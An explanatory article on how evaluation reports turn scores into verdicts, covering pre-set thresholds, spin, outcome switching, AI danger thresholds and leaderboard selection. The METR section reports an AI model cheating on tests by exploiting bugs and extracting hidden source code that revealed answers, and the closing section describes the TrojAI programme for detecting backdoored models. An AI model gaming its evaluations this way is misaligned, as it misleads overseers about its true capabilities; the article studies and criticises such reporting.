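# Pass thresholds set in advance and selective emphasis in evaluation reports

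## How test scores become a verdict

Evaluating something means judging how well it works by measuring it against a standard. Charities and government departments evaluate their programmes, drug companies evaluate medicines in clinical trials, and AI developers evaluate new models before release, partly to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Evaluators in all of these fields often set a threshold before testing starts, a score that will count as a success or a warning, so that nobody can pick a convenient standard after seeing the results. Even with a threshold, people still have to draw a conclusion from a set of scores and write the sentence at the top of the report, which is as far as many readers will get.

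Take an invented example, a school reading programme with ten targets. Before the first lesson its managers set every target at 80%.

| Target | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools that received their books | 80% | 95% | Yes |
| Teachers who finished the training | 80% | 94% | Yes |
| Eligible pupils who enrolled in the first month | 80% | 92% | Yes |
| Pupils who attended most sessions | 80% | 78% | No |
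| Pupils who borrowed a book every week | 80% | 77% | No |
| Parents who came to a meeting | 80% | 76% | No |
| Pupils who could read a set text aloud | 80% | 75% | No |
| Pupils who could answer questions about the text | 80% | 74% | No |
| Pupils who could retell it in their own words | 80% | 73% | No |
| Pupils who still read at that level six months later | 80% | 72% | No |

The programme's results averaged 80.6%, just over the 80% target. Its best result was 95%. It missed seven of its ten targets. All three statements are true, but a reader who saw only the first would think the programme a modest success, only the second a triumph, and only the third a failure. The average is above 80% because the three good results exceed the target by a total of 41 points, while the seven misses fall short by a total of 35. It also gives equal weight to delivering a box of books and a child's ability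 to read one, though probably nobody involved believes the two matter equally.

### The missing verdict rule

The table contains measures and pass thresholds. A measure is what the evaluators count, such as the share of pupils who could read a set text aloud. A pass threshold is a score, fixed in advance, that a result must reach to count as a success. Every threshold here is 80%. The managers never wrote down a verdict rule, which is a stated rule for turning several results into one overall conclusion. The headline is the claim that the authors put first in a title, summary or press release.

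Evaluation theorists have long treated combining results as a separate step. *Evaluation in Instructional Design* (2012), a textbook chapter, credits Michael Scriven with a four-step "logic of evaluation" from 1980. The evaluator chooses the criteria, sets the level of performance each requires, and measures the actual performance. The last step, as BetterEvaluation's *The application of the logic of evaluation to the real world* describes it, is to synthesise the results into a judgement. The managers of the reading programme carried out three of these four steps.

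Without a rule for combining the results, the conclusion stays open, because rules that all sound reasonable give opposite answers. The programme met three of its ten targets, and its average was 0.6 of a point above the pass mark. It failed if all or most of the targets must be met, but succeeded if the average must pass or if meeting any one target is enough.

Drug regulators have faced the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term "co-primary" endpoints when a drug must show a benefit on every one of its main measures, which is an "all must pass" rule. Other trials let sponsors claim success on any one of several main measures. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported the agency's warning that such trials will more often lead to the false conclusion that a drug works, since every extra measure is another chance of a lucky result. Researchers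 often avoid the problem by naming a primary outcome, the one measure they choose in advance to decide whether the study succeeded. If the reading programme's managers had chosen reading aloud, the programme would have failed by five points, whatever the other nine results were.

### Summary, emphasis, omission and switching

No summary can give every number equal space, and leaving detail out of a headline is not in itself misleading. A fair test is whether the full table would surprise someone who had read only the summary. An honest summary of the table could pass this test in one sentence: the programme delivered its books and training but missed seven of ten targets, including all four that tested reading.

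Selective emphasis misleads readers by giving favourable results prominence and playing down unfavourable ones, even though all of them appear somewhere in the report. For example, a report might open with "Programme beats its 80% target, with results as high as 95%" and print the whole table on page 14. Its authors could defend each figure, but the opening would still mislead someone who read only page 1.

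Medical researchers call this spin. In *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017) reviewed 35 studies of the practice and quoted a definition by Boutron and colleagues that many later researchers have built on. It applies to trials that found no statistically significant difference on the primary outcome, meaning that chance could easily have produced any difference seen. Spin covers reporting strategies, "whatever their motive", that still present the treatment as beneficial or distract the reader from the disappointing result. The clause about motive matters because an author can do this out of sincere enthusiasm, and a reader usually can't tell. Occasionally there is written evidence of the motive, as in an internal drug company email that Chiu and colleagues cite. Its subject line was "spinning Serpell", after the study's lead investigator, and its writer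 asked how to make an unfavourable comparison "sound better than it looks on the graphs".

Selective reporting goes further than selective emphasis because the authors leave unfavourable results out of the report altogether. If they delete the four reading tests from the table, six rows remain, the average rises to 85.3% and the programme has met half its targets. Researchers do not agree on what the term covers. Chiu and colleagues use "selective reporting" for dropping a disappointing result from the abstract while keeping it in the body of the paper. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, also count emphasis on particular outcomes as a form of selective outcome reporting. A clearer test is whether a patient reader of the whole report could find the missed target, which is possible after selective emphasis but not after selective reporting.

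Outcome switching means replacing the measure named in advance with a different one in the report. Suppose the managers had named reading aloud as their primary outcome, and the result was 75%. In the published report, they present teacher training, at 94%, as the programme's main objective and list reading aloud among the secondary results. Prieto and colleagues describe a classification that also includes dropping the original primary outcome entirely, introducing a new one, promoting a secondary one, or changing when the primary outcome is measured.

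Researchers may change a measure without meaning to deceive anyone, for example because a questionnaire proves unusable or a better test appears halfway through. Prieto and colleagues add that a mismatch between plan and report does not establish bias; a reader has to know when and why the authors made the change, and whether they disclosed it. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trial reports against the researchers' original plans and counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared the switch. They applied the same rule to themselves by disclosing two outcomes that they added at the end of their own study and that were not in their protocol.

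### When a favourable headline is fair

Now suppose that the ten results come from a first-year pilot. Before it began, the managers wrote that the pilot would test whether the scheme could run at all. It would succeed if the books arrived, the teachers finished their training and the pupils enrolled, each at 80% or better. The managers labelled the other seven targets minor for this purpose and included them to give next year's staff a baseline. With the same results as before, including the seven misses, "Pilot succeeds" is a fair headline.

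It is fair because the deciding targets were all met and the managers had chosen them before they knew the results. Drug trials work on a similar principle. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* places endpoints in a hierarchy by clinical importance and uses the primary ones as the basis for concluding that a study met its objectives. The report should still include the seven misses, and "Programme improves reading" would be an unfair headline even for the pilot, since every measure of reading fell short.

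The finished report could look identical if the managers had sorted their targets into major and minor after seeing the results. Pre-registration is meant to let outsiders check which came first. Researchers who pre-register enter their measures, thresholds and planned analysis in a dated outside record before they know the results. Clinical trial registers, as Goldacre and colleagues describe them, require researchers to list all their outcomes publicly, with a time stamp, at the start.

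The entry has to be precise, too. *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching* notes that investigators with a loosely defined outcome can try several versions of it and present the most flattering. "Could read a set text aloud" is loose because it leaves out how many mistakes are allowed. The result might be 75% with five mistakes allowed and 84% with ten. Prieto and colleagues describe a real case, a 2018 re-analysis of one randomised trial under eight definitions of a bleeding outcome. The estimated odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups and equals 1 when they are the same, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94. Depending on the definition, the treatment appeared to cut the odds by about three quarters or hardly at all.

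An older objection is that rules don't remove bias from the final synthesis. *The evolving syntheses of program value*, a reply to Scriven in *The American Journal of Evaluation*, questions whether such rules would reduce bias and predicts that it would move into the standards and weights instead. In the pilot, a manager who suspects that the reading scores will disappoint could label them minor on the first day, and the date stamp would show that the label was set in advance. The objection is right but incomplete. A register can't make a foolish weighting sensible, but weights set in advance are harder to manipulate than weights chosen afterwards, because the manager has to guess which results will turn out badly and expose the weighting to criticism before there are any good results to point to.

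### Danger thresholds

In safety testing the incentives are reversed. A danger threshold is a score or capability level, set in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. AI developers publish these thresholds, and the safeguards each one requires, in policies called safety frameworks. The central thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", covers harm that is significant but not severe. Developers publish their test results in model reports, also called model cards or system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) describes these reports as public documentation of the safety testing of newly deployed models.

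Suppose the same ten results were a model's scores on ten tests of skills that would help someone build a biological weapon, with a danger threshold of 80% on each test. "Seven of ten results were below 80%", the most damaging summary of the reading programme, would be the most reassuring one for the developer. The 95% that made a good headline for the programme would be the most alarming score, and the average of 80.6% would also look bad because it is above 80%. A developer who wanted to reassure readers would therefore report the number of tests below the threshold and leave out the average, whereas the programme's managers would do the reverse.

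"Most tests were fine" also means something different for a model: a reading programme with that result did most but not all of the good it was meant to do, while a model with that result showed a dangerous level of skill on some tests. Whether the other tests offset those results depends on how the tests relate to one another. If each test covers a separate route to a weapon, one high score is enough for concern. If each covers a necessary step on a single route, low scores on the remaining steps are reassuring, unless the user can manage those steps without help. A safety evaluation therefore needs a verdict rule as much as a reading programme does, and neither a count nor an average is obviously the right one.

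A developer may want its model to stay below a threshold because stronger safeguards cost money and can delay a release. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements about thresholds to experts, 166 of whom took part. Participants generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set and evaluated, and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below them. These are expert opinions about incentives, and the survey did not measure what companies have done. A developer may also have a reason to emphasize a dangerous skill, since it can be a selling point. In its September 2026 model report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the two as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

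Careless testing also has opposite effects in the two settings. It makes the reading programme look worse than it is if pupils underperform as a result, but it makes a model look safer than it is if the developer's staff make little effort to draw out what the model can do. Google acknowledges in its framework that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting a capability than its own assessors do, so it calls for conservative evaluations.

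Because a low score can have more than one cause, evaluators have developed thresholds that carry an explicit degree of confidence. Below a rule-out threshold, they judge that a dangerous capability is very probably absent. Above a rule-in threshold, they judge that it is very probably present. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives a model example. The evaluators in it pre-register that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence against expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. Human novices with an undergraduate science education score 60%, and the evaluators think the test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that does worse than the novices very probably lacks the skill. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and would call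 for further testing. The 60% score is therefore a rule-out threshold, and the example has no rule-in threshold. If a model scored 65%, it would be an overstatement to report that it had "passed the danger threshold". Reporting that the test "found no conclusive evidence of danger" would be true, but would hide the fact that the test had failed to rule the skill out.

An alert threshold is a score set below a danger threshold as an early warning that calls for closer testing. Google's alert thresholds may draw on expert assessment and other information as well as scores. The company sets them slightly below its Critical Capability Levels, in case a model reaches one of those levels before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which will usually centre on safeguards. If the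 company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may instead include updating the alert threshold. This can be reasonable, since a warning that comes far too early is not much use. But readers of a later model report would need to see both the old and new thresholds to know that an earlier model had already reached the old one.

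## How the same results can support different headlines

With a verdict rule, the reading programme's managers would have known what to conclude, though the conclusion might still have been wrong. An easy rule passes some useless programmes, and a strict one fails some good ones. Simple arithmetic is enough to calculate how often each error happens.

### Four verdict rules and their errors

Suppose a programme achieves nothing, and its evaluators run k separate tests. On each test there is a 5% chance of a false pass, meaning that luck alone lifts the result over the threshold. The programme avoids a false pass on one test with probability 0.95, on two with probability 0.95 × 0.95, and on all k with probability 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false pass is whatever remains:

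1 − 0.95^k

If a programme has no effect and each independent test has a 5% chance of passing anyway, evaluators who treat any pass as a success will wrongly report success 5% of the time with one test, 23% with five, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty.

Suppose the programme works and has a 90% chance of passing each of ten tests. The chance that it passes all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so an "all must pass" rule would fail it about two times in three.

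Both calculations assume that the tests are independent, so that luck on one doesn't affect luck on another. Ten tests of the same pupils on the same morning would not be independent. If the results always rose and fell together, ten tests would amount to one, and the two figures would go back to 5% and 90%. Most real sets of tests fall somewhere between complete independence and results that always move together.

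The table below gives the chance that ten independent results together count as a success under each rule, or as an alarm if the threshold marks danger. The "average" row also assumes that scores on every test follow a bell curve of the same width around their true values.

| Verdict rule | Useless programme or harmless model (5% on every test) | Good programme or broadly dangerous model (90% on every test) | Model dangerous by one route (90% on one test, 5% on nine) |
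|---|---|---|---|
| Any one test | 40% | Over 99.9% | 94% |
| Majority (six or more) | Under 0.01% | 99.8% | Under 0.01% |
| Average | Under 0.01% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.01% |
| All ten | Under 0.01% | 35% | Under 0.01% |

As a pass threshold, meeting any target is too generous and meeting all of them is too harsh. The majority and average rules look nearly perfect, but only because the first two columns describe programmes that are equally good or equally bad at everything. A programme might instead have a 90% chance of meeting each of six easy targets, such as delivering books, and a 5% chance of meeting each of the four that matter. It would meet a majority of its targets 60% of the time.

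The last column shows the same weakness in a danger threshold. A model that can help with one route to a weapon but not with nine others almost never sets off an alarm under the majority or average rule. If the threshold is 60%, and the model scores 95% on one test and 50% on the other nine, its average is 54.5%. Only the "any" rule reliably catches such a model, but it also raises a false alarm for four harmless models in ten. That rate seems reasonable if an alarm leads to closer testing, but high if it leads straight to expensive safeguards.

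The "all" rule makes more sense when the tests cover necessary steps on a single route. A user who depends on the model for ten steps, with one try at each and a 90% chance of success per try, completes all ten 35% of the time. With two tries at each step, the chance of completing all ten rises to 90%.

### The best of several attempts

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is:

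1 − (1 − p)^N

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set for two models. GPT-5.5, the older model, completed it in two of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 20%, a user with ten tries has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. For a danger threshold, it can be more honest to report the result over several attempts, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

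The formula exaggerates the gain when some tasks are much harder than others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model released in September 2026, gives results on a test of reverse-engineering software. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task were equally hard, the formula would predict 96% within four, so Sol presumably kept failing the same tasks. Astra solved 88.0% in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI labelled both kinds of score and used the single-attempt scores in its comparison table, which is the right choice for a claim about ordinary performance.

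Choosing the highest of several scores inflates a result even when every candidate is equally good. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of a score, roughly how far a measured score typically falls from the true one. If scores follow a bell curve, the higher score of two equally good candidates is on average 0.56σ above their true score. The highest of ten is on average 1.54σ above it, and the highest of fifty is 2.25σ above it.

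In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused some of the largest AI developers of benefiting from this effect on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. The researchers found that developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model before publishing one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025.

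To test how much this could affect scores, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four rival models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine rivals between them. The team had a stake in the matter. The Logic counted eight of the 13 authors as affiliated with Cohere, an AI company, or its research arm, and the paper acknowledges that some authors had submitted models to the leaderboard.

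LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the charge, since a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise. LMArena also said that a policy it had published in March 2024 let any developer test as many variants as the site had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

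The sharper dispute is over the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported two inconsistent estimates, about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that they chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It put the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

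On a bell curve, a gain of 11 points from 50 entries implies a standard deviation (σ) of about 5 points. In the experiment with test models that the researchers called Aya-Vision, the margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a σ of about 10. A gain of 50 points from twenty variants would require a σ of about 27, and a gain of 100 from ten would require about 65. Chance variation alone is too small to produce such gains, so the simulated gains are plausible only if the variants really differed in quality.

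If the variants did differ in quality, part of the gain was legitimate, because the developer had found a better model. New votes separate that part from luck, because a score that was high by luck falls as they come in. Under the policy that LMArena updated in September 2025, the score of a model tested before its release is labeled "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. This deals with luck, provided readers notice the label. Singh and colleagues also wanted every score published permanently and a strict limit on private variants, for example three at a time.

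Collecting fresh votes does not stop a developer from tailoring a model to the leaderboard's voters. According to The Decoder, Meta acknowledged that it had entered a version of Llama 4 optimised for the benchmark, and the unoptimised version did significantly worse. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. The researchers never saw the scores of Meta's 27 private variants, so it is still unknown how much Meta gained from them.

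### Scores close to a threshold

McCaslin and colleagues' example of a rule-out threshold was 60% on a multiple-choice test. Suppose a model answers 100 such questions and gets 55 right. The score is below 60%, but another 100 questions of the same kind might have gone differently. The usual 95% interval shows how much differently:

s ± 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

Here, s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. The formula uses 1.96 because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its middle. For 55 out of 100, it gives 0.55 ± 0.098, or about 45% to 65%. The 60% threshold falls inside that range, so the result does not establish that the model is below it. A score of 65% would not establish that the model is above the threshold either, since its interval runs from about 56% to 74%.

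The headline "The model scored below the threshold" would be true, but "Testing ruled the capability out" would not. With 100 questions, the model would have to score 50% or less for the whole interval to fall below 60%. A 60% rule-out threshold on a 100-question test is therefore in effect a 50% threshold, unless the evaluators ignore the margin of error.

More questions narrow the interval. If d is the distance between the score and the threshold, also as a fraction, the number needed is:

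n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

To rule the capability out against a threshold of 60%, an evaluator needs 381 questions if the model scores 55%, about 2,340 if it scores 58%, and about 9,300 if it scores 59%, because halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number. An evaluator who cares only about the upper end of the range can replace 1.96 with 1.645, which reduces the 381 to 268. But a model whose true rate is 55% will score above 55% on about half of all tests, and 381 questions would then be too few. For an 80% chance of ruling the capability out, the evaluator should use 2.8 in place of 1.96 and write about 780 questions.

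Large samples are hard to collect when each question takes an expert days to write, and harder when each one is a simulated network attack. In the AISI tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the corporate-network attack in seven of ten attempts. The Wilson interval for its true success rate, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from about 40% to 89%. On expert-level hacking challenges, OpenAI reports AISI's results as 95.0% ± 9.8% for Sol, a range that extends to an impossible 104.8%, and 85.0% ± 11.6% for GPT-5.5. Sol was probably the stronger model, since it did better on both kinds of task, but the hacking scores alone would be weak evidence of that.

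These intervals cover only chance variation in which questions the model got and how it answered them. They leave out any error in the threshold, which in this example came from testing a limited number of human novices, and the effect of the evaluators' decisions about what counts as a right answer.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same testing software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

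The evaluators then had to decide how to score a task that the model had cheated on.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each of the three treatments can distort the result. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability. But it might have managed the task honestly if it had tried, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Discarding the attempts can remove whole tasks from the evaluation. When METR did this, it had no data left for several of its long tasks, which are the ones that distinguish strong models from each other, and the interval became almost useless.

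The first figure is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. A reader who saw only that result would reasonably rule out 270 hours, but a different scoring decision was enough to produce it.

METR put 11.3 hours first because that figure follows its standard method and is therefore comparable with results for earlier models. In its summary, METR warned readers about the cheating before giving any number, and said that none of the three was a robust measurement. By contrast, in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR could lead with a range of 75 to 350 minutes and put its best estimate, 2 hours 42 minutes, in brackets.

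OpenAI's summary of the evaluation gave none of the three figures. It said that METR did not consider the result robust, linked to the full report, and suggested that the cheating might reflect better instruction-following and training for persistence. Journalists mostly led with the cheating, as in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

OpenAI's omission is defensible, since a number makes a poor headline when the evaluators who produced it distrust it. But without the figures, readers can't tell that the estimates differed by a factor of more than twenty. METR still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" danger threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on the time horizon.

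### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must learn to play without instructions. To play them, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gave both scores in the first sentence of *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with 62.7% first. The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize said that a shared interface gives it an "apples-to-apples comparison across providers". The 99.9% came from a Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. This score measures how well the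 model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

OpenAI gave only the 99.9% figure, near the top of its announcement and again in a table of results. In a footnote to the table, it said it had used its own harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the case for those settings in July, before Astra's release. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game from scratch each time. ChatGPT does neither. With both settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

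This is a good argument for reporting 99.9%, but not for OpenAI's comparison. Its table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which makes the gap 55 points rather than the 92 in the table. OpenAI's own July experiment suggests that Sol would have done considerably better with the settings used for Astra's 99.9%. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the mismatched pair without a caveat. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, led with the standard-harness score.

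The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 percentage points higher than at maximum effort in the standard harness. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result, clearly labelled.

If someone had set an 80% threshold for this benchmark without naming a harness, Astra would have scored above or below it depending on which harness was used. A buyer comparing models would want the standard score. The adapter score is more relevant to a danger threshold, since people who misuse a model will use whatever set-up works best.

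### Remedies from clinical trials and their costs

Trial statisticians have several ways to keep a long list of outcomes from making it too easy to claim success. All of them require researchers to commit to their choices before seeing the data, and each involves a tradeoff.

The simplest safeguard is to name one primary outcome in advance. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false pass, however many secondary outcomes the researchers measure. But the trial's verdict then depends entirely on that outcome. If a treatment helps patients in a way that the primary outcome doesn't capture, the trial fails, and the researchers can present the other benefit only as something to test in the next trial.

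Co-primary outcomes must all succeed for a trial to count as a success, which guards against accepting a treatment that does well on one important measure and badly on another. Adding more outcomes never makes a false success more likely, so each can be tested at the full 5% level, but it does make a true success less likely. Two independent outcomes with a 90% chance each will both succeed 81% of the time, and ten will all succeed 35% of the time. To restore a 90% chance overall, each of the ten would need a 99% chance, which under the usual two-sided test takes nearly three-quarters more participants.

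Researchers can also test their outcomes in a fixed order, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. The chance of any false claim stays at or below 5% because they test each outcome only if all the earlier ones succeeded. The drawback is that one early failure prevents them from claiming success on any later outcome. In the reading programme, managers who put reading aloud first could claim nothing, not even the delivery of the books, while managers who followed the order of the table could claim three successes.

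Corrections for multiple tests keep every outcome eligible but make it harder for each to pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so ten tests at an overall 5% level get 0.5% each. This limits the chance of any false pass to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. A real effect that had a 90% chance of passing at the 5% level has about a two-thirds chance at 0.5%, and restoring the 90% chance takes about 60% more participants. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It tests the strongest result at 0.5%, the next strongest at 5% divided by nine, and so on until one fails.

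When a threshold marks danger, correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms, but it also cuts the chance of detecting a single dangerous capability from 90% to about two-thirds. It would be safer to clear a model only if every test rules out danger, as with co-primary outcomes. If each test wrongly clears a dangerous model 5% of the time, a model that is dangerous on even one test has at most a 5% chance of being cleared. But a harmless model with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests would pass them all only 35% of the time. The rest of the time, its developer would face more testing or unnecessary safeguards.

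For the GPT-5.6 System Card, OpenAI simulated how often Sol and GPT-5.5 would give disallowed answers in everyday use, and compared the two models category by category. It flagged differences that chance alone would produce less than 10% of the time, "without correcting for multiple comparisons". At that threshold, ten independent comparisons between two identical models would flag at least one difference up to 65% of the time. Two differences stood out, a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and a fall in disallowed mental health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%. Skipping the correction was cautious for the rise, because it is better to look into a false warning than to miss a real one, but lenient for the fall, because it made an improvement easier to claim.

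## Programme reports compared with their own targets

An outsider can check a programme's headline claim only if the programme published a target before its results came in. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, published a target in 2019 that was precise to three decimal places. Readers can trace that target from the call for proposals to the final report nearly seven years later, and see where it stops appearing.

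### TrojAI's target

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI to find hidden backdoors, or Trojans, in AI models. Someone who tampers with a model's training can teach it to behave normally until it meets a particular trigger. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), the call for proposals, gives the example of a self-driving car that recognises stop signs correctly unless one has a yellow sticky note on it, in which case the car mistakes it for a speed limit sign. Research teams had to write software that inspects a finished model and gives the probability that it contains a Trojan. A separate team would run the software on models the researchers had never seen.

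The call specified the measure, which is known as cross-entropy loss or the log score. If p is the probability that the software gives to a Trojan, its loss on one model is:

−ln(p) if the model has a Trojan, and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

The software's score is its average loss over all the models, so lower is better. The score is 0 if the software is certain and right every time, and infinite if it is certain and wrong even once. Answering 50% for every model, which requires no analysis of them, scores ln 2, or about 0.693.

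TrojAI's goal for every stage was to "close half the distance between random guessing and perfect performance". With Trojans in half the models, that meant a loss of 0.347. With Trojans in 2% of them, informed guessing would already give a loss of 0.098, so the goal became 0.049. Once the researchers reached the goal, the programme could move on to a harder stage. TrojAI had a measure, a pass threshold and something close to a verdict rule in writing before anyone submitted software.

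Software that always gave a 71% probability to the right answer would have a loss of 0.3465. Real software is sometimes wrong, and the measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. For example, a hypothetical detector that judges 90 models out of 100 correctly would pass with a loss of 0.325 if it were always 90% confident in its answer, but fail with a loss of 0.47 if it were always 99% confident.

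### Round 1 and its held-out results

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. In August 2020, its *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* announced the "exciting news" that submissions had met the criterion, a loss below 0.3465, and that the round was complete. NIST congratulated everyone who had taken part. It had also run the successful submissions on a held-out set of models to check whether the teams had merely tuned their software to the test set. The last column below assumes that the single interval figure NIST printed beside each result is a half-width, to be added to and subtracted from the loss.

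| Submission | Held-out loss | Interval figure | Below 0.3465? | Range if the figure is a half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IceTorch, 24 July | 0.225 | 0.098 | Yes | 0.127 to 0.323 |
| IceTorch, 27 July | 0.233 | 0.083 | Yes | 0.150 to 0.317 |
| Perspecta | 0.281 | 0.117 | Yes | 0.164 to 0.398 |
| trojaicy | 0.399 | 0.123 | No | 0.276 to 0.523 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 | 0.127 | No | 0.287 to 0.541 |

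Three of the five submissions met the criterion on the held-out models. NIST wrote that "several of the teams" had beaten it. Two of the four teams had, since IceTorch entered two of the three successful submissions. "Several" slightly overstates this, but NIST printed all five results directly above the sentence, so any reader could count them.

The verdict is defensible. Under the call for proposals, the researchers move from stage to stage as one group, so one good submission was enough to finish a round. NIST used the held-out results to check that verdict, and they are less reassuring than the announcement suggests. All five submissions had already passed on the test set, but two of them failed on new models. Some decline is normal when only the best scores go forward, as the previous section explains.

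NIST did not explain whether its interval figures were half-widths or whole widths, and the difference affects which results definitely meet the target. If they are half-widths, only IceTorch's two submissions are below 0.3465 across their whole range. Perspecta's pass and both misses could have been reversed with a different sample of models. If they are whole widths, Perspecta's range is also entirely below 0.3465, with an upper end of 0.340, and Cassandra-XF definitely misses the target.

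The figures are probably half-widths, because the hypothetical detector that was 90% confident would have a half-width of about 0.13 on 100 models, close to the figures for the three weaker submissions. If so, one team clearly beat the criterion, and the other three teams' results were too uncertain to show whether they did.

According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, a software bug also left two models in the test set labelled as poisoned when they contained no trigger. A good detector that gave each of these a 5% chance of containing a Trojan would have been right, but would have received a loss of 3.0 for each. Averaged over 100 models, the two errors add 0.06 to its score, a large penalty when the pass mark is 0.3465. If anything, this made Round 1 harder to pass than NIST had intended.

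### The later rounds

Round 2 used more varied models and a new kind of trigger, a photo filter that changes the whole image. In October 2020, Kulp-McDowall (2020), in *Round 3 is Now Live!*, told participants that the organisers were moving straight on to Round 3 "given the current progress and concerns over false positives in the Round ...". A false positive here is a clean model that the software flags as poisoned. Kulp-McDowall did not claim that anyone had met a target, and his message had no table of held-out results like the one for Round 1.

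There is no known published criterion for Round 2 or any later round. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, which documents the Round 2 models in detail, gives none. The original rule would produce the same threshold of 0.347 for any round in which half the models had Trojans, as in Rounds 2 and 3, and at least one Round 3 competitor still described 0.3465 as the target. The threshold therefore probably carried over, but these rounds can't fairly be counted as hits or misses without a published target.

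One team's scores on both sets of models survive in a copy of its notes, which a user called jiachengyu posted on a code-sharing site.

| Round | Test loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

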